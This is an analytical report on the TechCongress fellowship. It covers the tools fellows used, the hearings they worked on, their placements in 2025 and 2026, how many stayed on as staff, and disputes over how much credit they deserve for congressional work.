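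Moore supplied the study's opening questions, and *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* states that it did not probe for weaknesses as a typical evaluation would. Shorr put suggestions for changing TechCongress's operations in a separate, confidential report. He had no comparison group, such as similar offices without a fellow, and he did not interview anyone who received a fellow's letters. His interviews are good evidence of how fellows worked and what their supervisors thought of them, but they cannot show how much would have happened without the fellows.

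Shorr asked the ten fellows which tools they had used in their most significant work.

| Tool | Fellows who named it |
|---|---|
| Letters to agencies or companies | 7 |
| Staffing hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Resolutions | 1 |
| Amendments | 1 |
| Commissioning studies | 1 |
| Finding information quickly | 1 |

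Letters came first because they are quick, fairly easy to learn, and can embarrass an agency into acting. One fellow strongly favored them, while another thought an office that really cared about a problem should legislate. Shorr attributed the scarcity of bills to their difficulty and the time they take. The sample must also have contributed, since half the fellows had been in Congress for only about three months.

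Fellows were especially well suited to meetings with lobbyists and other visitors. Visitors make technical claims in private, often to an aide who can't test them, and a fellow can ask how the technology works. Shorr called fellows in this role "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors", and both fellows and supervisors told him the role was useful. Some committee offices received such visitors almost constantly.

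Fellows and supervisors said the member's committee assignments explained seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow. When Shorr asked which issues had drawn offices in, the most common answer was that technology touches everything. Three fellows used those words, and six of the seven supervisors said something similar. Both answers can be true, but members tend to want an expert on subjects they have some power over.

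Fellows took on responsibility within a month or two. In the first month, one noticed that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Another filled in for a colleague who left after two months. A third soon took meetings alone, though he admitted that at first he had probably made more work for his colleagues, who had to fix his work. People said that fellows became fully effective after about a year, which is when most of them leave.

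Supervisors were pleased with the results. One preferred TechCongress fellows to some from the Robert Wood Johnson programme, Moore's original model, who tended to want to observe. Another rated them above AAAS fellows, who found it hard to work outside their research specialty. One supervisor kept fellows away from partisan subjects altogether, but another thought they had better political instincts than people gave them credit for.

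### The activist's objection

One fellow with long experience of policy rejected the programme's premise. The fellow attributed success in Congress to being "an activist more than a technologist", and thought it had little to do with translating engineering for lawyers. The fellow valued the campaigner's skill of breaking a problem into pieces small enough to act on, and believed an engineer's deeper knowledge went beyond what an office could use.

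Shorr thought this went too far. Another fellow had clashed with two TechCongress colleagues, one current and one former, over an issue within his own expertise, and came away warier of overconfidence in fields he did not know. Deep knowledge of a subject can evidently stop a well-meaning office from making a mistake. The activist also conceded that there were too few technologists with policy experience to fill a class. Shorr advised recruiting one or two such people for each class to guide the others. The others, Shorr thought, should find out what their member cares about, work out where their own knowledge applies, and do something nobody else in the office is doing.

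This reply is a large concession, as the DMARC letter shows. The standard was public, and security specialists already recommended it. Someone had to understand the standard, but choosing a fix that one official had the legal power to order was a campaigner's skill.

### The Zuckerberg hearings and the class of 2019

In April 2018, during Shorr's study, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress for about ten hours over two days. Many members questioned him ineffectively. A fellow who had prepared one of them told Shorr that this was "a product of the lack of in-house technical capacity", and that Moore should cite the hearings from then on. Moore later called the hearings a low point for Congress in TechCongress's announcement of its 2020 class.

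The hearings showed that many members understood Facebook poorly, but they are weaker evidence that fellows were the remedy. The fellow's view that his or her own office was an exception is a participant's judgment. Each member also gets only a few minutes at a time with a witness, so even a well-briefed questioner has difficulty pursuing an evasive answer.

Gimbi ignored the hearings and enjoyed a week without requests for meetings. Bukky Adebayo, who worked for Udall on broadband and children's privacy, wrote in *2018 Fellow Reflections* that the hearings helped her see how hard it is to legislate on technology. She decided she could do more good by influencing product design, and left for Microsoft.

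Congressional offices became more interested in fellows. In 2018, seven offices were interested in Pratt, which tied the programme's record. The eight fellows in 2019 each received offers from an average of nearly eight offices, according to TechCongress. Five worked for Democrats and three for Republicans. Eric Mill worked on election security for Amy Klobuchar and the Senate Rules Committee, Emily Paul on criminal justice and technology for Representative Mark Takano, and Nate Wilkins on cybersecurity for Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

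Aaron Barruga spent the year working on technology and national security for Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican. That December, Congress's annual defence bill included a fellowship that Cotton wrote with Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat. It lets the Defense Department place people trained in science and engineering in its own offices, or in congressional offices that deal with defence, for a year at federal pay. Moore (2021) said in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* that the fellowship was modelled on TechCongress. He did not credit Barruga, but Cotton's office probably asked Barruga about it. The law's stated purpose is to increase the number of technical specialists the Defense Department employs, so Congress copied the fellowship without committing to hire the fellows itself.

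## The classes of 2020 to 2026: offices, issues and results

### The technologist on an antitrust inquiry

Anna Lenhart came to TechCongress in January 2020 from IBM, where she had worked on automated decision systems for federal agencies. She expected to spend the year on rules for such systems, but instead joined the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, which was investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. She told Hendrix (2023), in *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer*, that much of the conduct under investigation relied on automated systems anyway. For instance, an algorithm determines whether Amazon's own product gets the main purchase button on a page where rival sellers offer the same thing.

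The committee had opened the inquiry in June 2019 and sent the four companies requests for information that September, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Digital Markets Investigation*. Lenhart arrived early in 2020 as a technical expert, Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Division Adds Staff to Tech Antitrust Investigation* reported. She studied the markets for cloud computing and web browsers, and read company documents on how the platforms developed competing products using data about businesses that depended on them.

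TechCongress says its fellows helped draft the subcommittee's report, and in this case the congressional record supports the claim. The House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) names Lenhart as "Technologist" and has chapters on both of her markets. It also names 36 other staff and legal fellows. One was Lina Khan, who led the inquiry, according to Lenhart, and later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The team had nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people.

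The report came out in October 2020, and the committee adopted it the following April. The main bills that followed from it failed. Lenhart, who had stayed in Congress to work on technology bills, told Hendrix that she was "devastated". She explained that new rules for technology companies need 60 votes in the Senate, whereas the climate law of 2022 needed only 50 because it worked through tax incentives. She added that constituents call their representatives about health care and inflation, but rarely about app stores. Congress did give the FTC more money, and Lenhart thinks that is partly why the agency began hiring technologists.

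### Oversight from home

Crystal Grant, a geneticist, started her fellowship in the summer of 2020 and spent all of it working from home. She chose Senator Elizabeth Warren's oversight team because Democrats were then in the minority, so Warren's bills had little chance of passing. She did work on three bills, but none was introduced.

Letters and investigations were more successful, according to the account she wrote for TechCongress. She examined how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated the risk of dying from COVID for people of colour, and says the agency corrected its figures as a result. She writes that her review of studies on racial bias in medical devices led the Food and Drug Administration to act, and that her questions about bias in clinical algorithms prompted the first federal investigation of the subject. She also worked on software that landlords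 use to screen tenants, but reports no result from that.

Travis Moore probably describes the same CDC episode on a New America page, where he credits fellows with "revealing" that the agency was not tracking minority deaths accurately. Grant's version is more modest and easier to believe. Still, she is the only witness to the causal link, and other people were pressing the same agencies in 2020. Some of her material came from published studies and from epidemiologists she followed on Twitter. Like Wyden's letter on forged email, her office's letters may have made an agency answer for a problem that specialists had already found.

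### Two bills that stalled

B Cavello served with Wyden in 2021 and worked on algorithmic accountability, the effort to make companies assess the harm their automated decisions may do. In 2022, Lacey Strahm worked on a national privacy law for Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both now teach new fellows about these efforts, which TechCongress describes as the fellowship "at its peak".

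Neither effort produced a law at the time. Wyden's Algorithmic Accountability Act never came to a vote in that Congress. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act got further, clearing the House committee almost unanimously before running into opposition from California Democrats, as Hendrix told Lenhart. She replied that nearly every member of either party will say yes to a privacy law, but that the coalition splits over the details. A fellow can help with the details, but better drafting would not have resolved the California delegation's objections.

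TechCongress has not published an account of what either fellow drafted. However, it deserves credit for using two failed bills to teach newcomers, because most bills fail.

### The Haugen and Altman hearings

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave Congress internal documents about the harm the company's products did. TechCongress says fellows were "managing the investigation" into her allegations. It also says fellows helped organise the Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in May 2023 with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It does not name the fellows involved in either case.

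The Haugen claim is plausible in part. TechCongress lists the Senate Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection, which took her testimony, as a host office, so a fellow may well have worked on the inquiry, but it would be unusual for someone on a one-year placement to manage it. The list offers less evidence about the Altman hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee that held it, and his personal office has hosted fellows, but the list gives no years and one of those fellows served in 2018.

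In the Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a profile by one of TechCongress's funders, Moore found both hearings "much more thoughtful" than the Zuckerberg hearings of 2018. He also counted four technology hearings in the Senate Judiciary Committee in the two years before Zuckerberg testified, and eleven in less than a year of the Congress that began in January 2023.

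The improvement may be real, but the witnesses were very different. Haugen had come to expose her former employer and Altman was asking for regulation, so members faced less evasion. Moore also credits technologists on congressional staffs with much of Congress's interest in AI. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a more obvious cause, though technologists may have affected how members acted on that interest.

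### Defence amendments and research grants

Joel Burke, who had worked at an AI start-up, joined in January 2022 and spent his fellowship with Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican. He later worked for Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota and helped shape the office's approach to AI legislation. He took part in the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings in late 2023 where senators heard from experts and company executives.

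Burke writes for TechCongress that amendments he drafted went into the annual defence bill and became law. Few other fellows from this period claim to have written law. He does not identify the amendments, so readers cannot look them up or tell which ones he drafted during the fellowship. The forums, at least, took place after a 2022 fellowship would have ended.

Lars Schönander, from the class of January 2024, joined the staff of Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, on the Senate Small Business Committee. He spent much of his time on the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which federal agencies fund research by small companies. Staff can ask the Congressional Research Service for data analysis, but he found that data science was not its speciality. He analysed the programme's records himself to support draft legislation, and used the federal database of contracts to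 answer a colleague's questions.

He also used public sources to look for grant recipients with risky foreign ties. At a March hearing, he writes, Ernst named a company whose chief executive sat on the boards of investment vehicles associated with a Chinese state-owned bank. A report he had worked on came out that May, and Bloomberg, Politico and *National Review* covered it. Few other fellows describe their technical skill leading so directly to a public result. The result he describes is publicity, and he does not claim that an agency cut off a grant.

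### Where the fellows of 2025 and 2026 went

TechCongress publishes a sentence or so on each fellow's post. The table counts the posts TechCongress announced for 2025 and 2026. A fellow is counted under every subject named in the announcement, however little time the fellow spends on it.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows placed | 14 | 15 |
| Democratic offices | 7 | 8 |
| Republican offices | 7 | 6 |
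| Party not stated | 0 | 1 |
| Personal offices | 8 | 10 |
| Committees | 6 | 5 |
| AI | 8 | 9 |
| Privacy | 2 | 5 |
| Antitrust or competition | 4 | 1 |
| Export controls | 2 | 1 |
| Energy or the electricity grid | 1 | 3 |

AI is the most common issue in both years and both parties, and its share hardly changed. The other changes involve only a few people, so one office's preference could explain any of them. Energy work rose partly because of AI. Jeremy Yu, for example, covers both subjects, including power lines, permits and data centres, for Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican.

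Fellows' privacy work splits by party more sharply than their AI work. All seven fellows with privacy in their portfolios went to Democrats, and all three with export controls went to Republican committee staff. This pattern may not last, since Strahm worked on privacy for a Republican only four years before the 2026 class arrived.

Committee placements were less evenly split between the parties in 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers. Four fellows served on Republican majority staffs and two on Democratic minority staffs. In 2026, each party's committee staffs had two fellows. Another fellow served at House Appropriations, but TechCongress does not say on which party's staff.

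The fellowship can differ greatly between offices, as two of the 2026 posts show. Alexander Koch works for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on two closely related subjects, export controls and semiconductors, so he has time to become an expert in the law he is helping to oversee. Stephen Duraiswamy works for Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, on space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education, which is close to the ordinary job of a personal-office aide.

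A few fellows work on how Congress itself operates, although TechCongress tells applicants that they will probably advise on technology policy rather than on an office's own use of technology. La Chiara Landrum is helping the House Appropriations Committee keep better track of its public meetings, and Evan Straka's work for Senator Mark Warner includes using AI to improve how staff research and process information.

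Five of the 15 posts in 2026 were with hosts that had also taken a fellow in 2025: Rounds, House Appropriations, the House select committee on China, the majority staff of House Foreign Affairs and the Democratic staff of House Judiciary. Their supervisors evidently like the fellows' work, but the five hosts differ in whether they then pay for it themselves.

### Who stays in Congress, and where the others go

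Five of the 14 fellows from 2025 took permanent staff jobs, according to TechCongress:

- Rahul Hebbar stayed with House Foreign Affairs to work on export controls for emerging technology.
- Ilona Bodnar stayed with the Senate Homeland Security Committee as a technical policy adviser.
- Dhruv Kathuria stayed with Representative Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat.
- Joshua Chavez stayed with Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican.
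- Connor Sandagata moved from Rounds's office to that of Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican.

House Foreign Affairs best supports TechCongress's theory that offices given a free expert will go on to pay for one. The committee hired Hebbar and then took Koch as well, adding to its expertise. Rounds's office did not keep Sandagata and took another fellow at no cost. Lummis, who had hosted a different fellow, Matt Burtell, hired Sandagata, so a fellow can persuade one office of the value of a technologist and find a job in another.

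Permanent jobs can also lead technologists into general work. Kathuria's new portfolio includes labour, trade and manufacturing as well as telecommunications and emerging technology. An office with a small staff needs him to cover this range, but it leaves him less time for work only he can do.

These five brought TechCongress's total to 35. The organisation describes this as the number of alumni "serving as staffers", but it added the five to 30 earlier conversions, and some of those people have since left. For example, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, hired Lenhart in 2021, as TechCongress' *Politico's Morning Tech* records, but Lenhart left after two years. She later advised the White House science office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anna Lenhart*. The 35 are therefore best read as everyone who has ever converted, a little over a quarter of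 the fellows placed by the end of 2025.

Moore estimated in 2023 that Congress needed about 60 technologists on its permanent staff to have one in the room whenever members discussed policy, according to Siegel Family Endowment. He put the number at the time at just under 30 and aimed to help Congress reach 60 by 2026. Conversions alone cannot have closed that gap, since they had reached only 35 over the programme's whole life, including people who had since left.

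He wants fellows to stay because he thinks they become far more useful with time. He told the endowment that a fellow's output triples each year, from one unit of work in the first year to 27 in the fourth. Nobody has measured this, and the tripling is surely a figure of speech. The general idea is more convincing, since Burke did some of his most prominent AI work after his fellowship and Lenhart built Trahan's technology portfolio from nothing. But offices keep the people who impress them most, so those who stay would probably look unusually productive even if experience made no difference.

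Moore says that TechCongress originally planned for technologists to work on hard problems for a year and then return to industry. TechCongress reports that about a third of alumni work in government, a third in civil society or think tanks, and a third in industry, mostly in jobs that involve policy. Grant studies biosecurity at the Council on Strategic Risks, and Burke went to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Schönander won a place on an MBA course and plans to work in manufacturing. Eric Mill, who worked on election security in 2019, was head of security for Google's Chrome browser by early 2021, according to New America.

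Companies that hire former fellows gain employees who know how congressional offices make decisions, which is useful when the companies lobby those offices.

By early December 2026, TechCongress had not announced how many of the 2026 class would stay in Congress. Mid-career fellows were still serving, and the previous year's list had not appeared until December. TechCongress had not named the class of 2027 either.

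### Who gets the credit

Most work in Congress goes out under a member's name after many people have contributed to it. A fellow often joins an effort halfway through and leaves before it ends. Offices also tend to choose fellows for subjects they already care about, so some of the letters and hearings would have happened without the fellows. Even the antitrust report, which lists its staff, does not show what each person contributed.

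Victoria Houed, a 2020 fellow, worked on broadband and pandemic relief for Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. She remembers being "in the room" when Congress provided the money to connect people, which TechCongress puts at $7 billion. Moore told New America in January 2021 that a fellow had "authored" many billions of dollars in broadband funding, and he almost certainly meant her. The two accounts could both be true if she wrote the first draft of a provision that party leaders then negotiated, but "authored" makes her sound like the person who decided on the funding.

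In the same interview, Moore said that two fellows had "teamed up" to create the Defense Department's technology fellowship. Three months later, in his testimony to the House, he credited only Senators Cotton and Shaheen. He had good reason to be tactful, since legislators do not like to hear that their staff wrote their laws. Moore may have understated the fellows' role in his testimony and overstated it in the interview, which was aimed at prospective applicants.

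The strongest claim on TechCongress's current list of achievements is "driving" the enactment of the law that bans imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang, but TechCongress names no fellow, office or provision. It claims only that fellows contributed to the National Secure Data Service Act, which became part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and this is easier to accept.

TechCongress judges fellows more by what they learn than by the standard such a list implies, and it tells applicants that passing a bill during the fellowship is "honestly rare". This is fair to someone with ten months in a new profession, and by this measure Grant's three lost bills count for little against her. It is less useful to a funder or taxpayer who wants to know whether Congress makes better decisions, because a fellow could learn a great deal in an office that ignored all of their advice.

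Julie Lin, a hardware engineer who left Microsoft for the class of 2022, struggled with the lack of measurement. In engineering, she could measure whether something worked. In Congress, she told TechCongress, a bill could suddenly gain momentum and even people working on it might not know why. She and another former fellow have been building a tool to map the companies, personal histories and other influences behind legislation.
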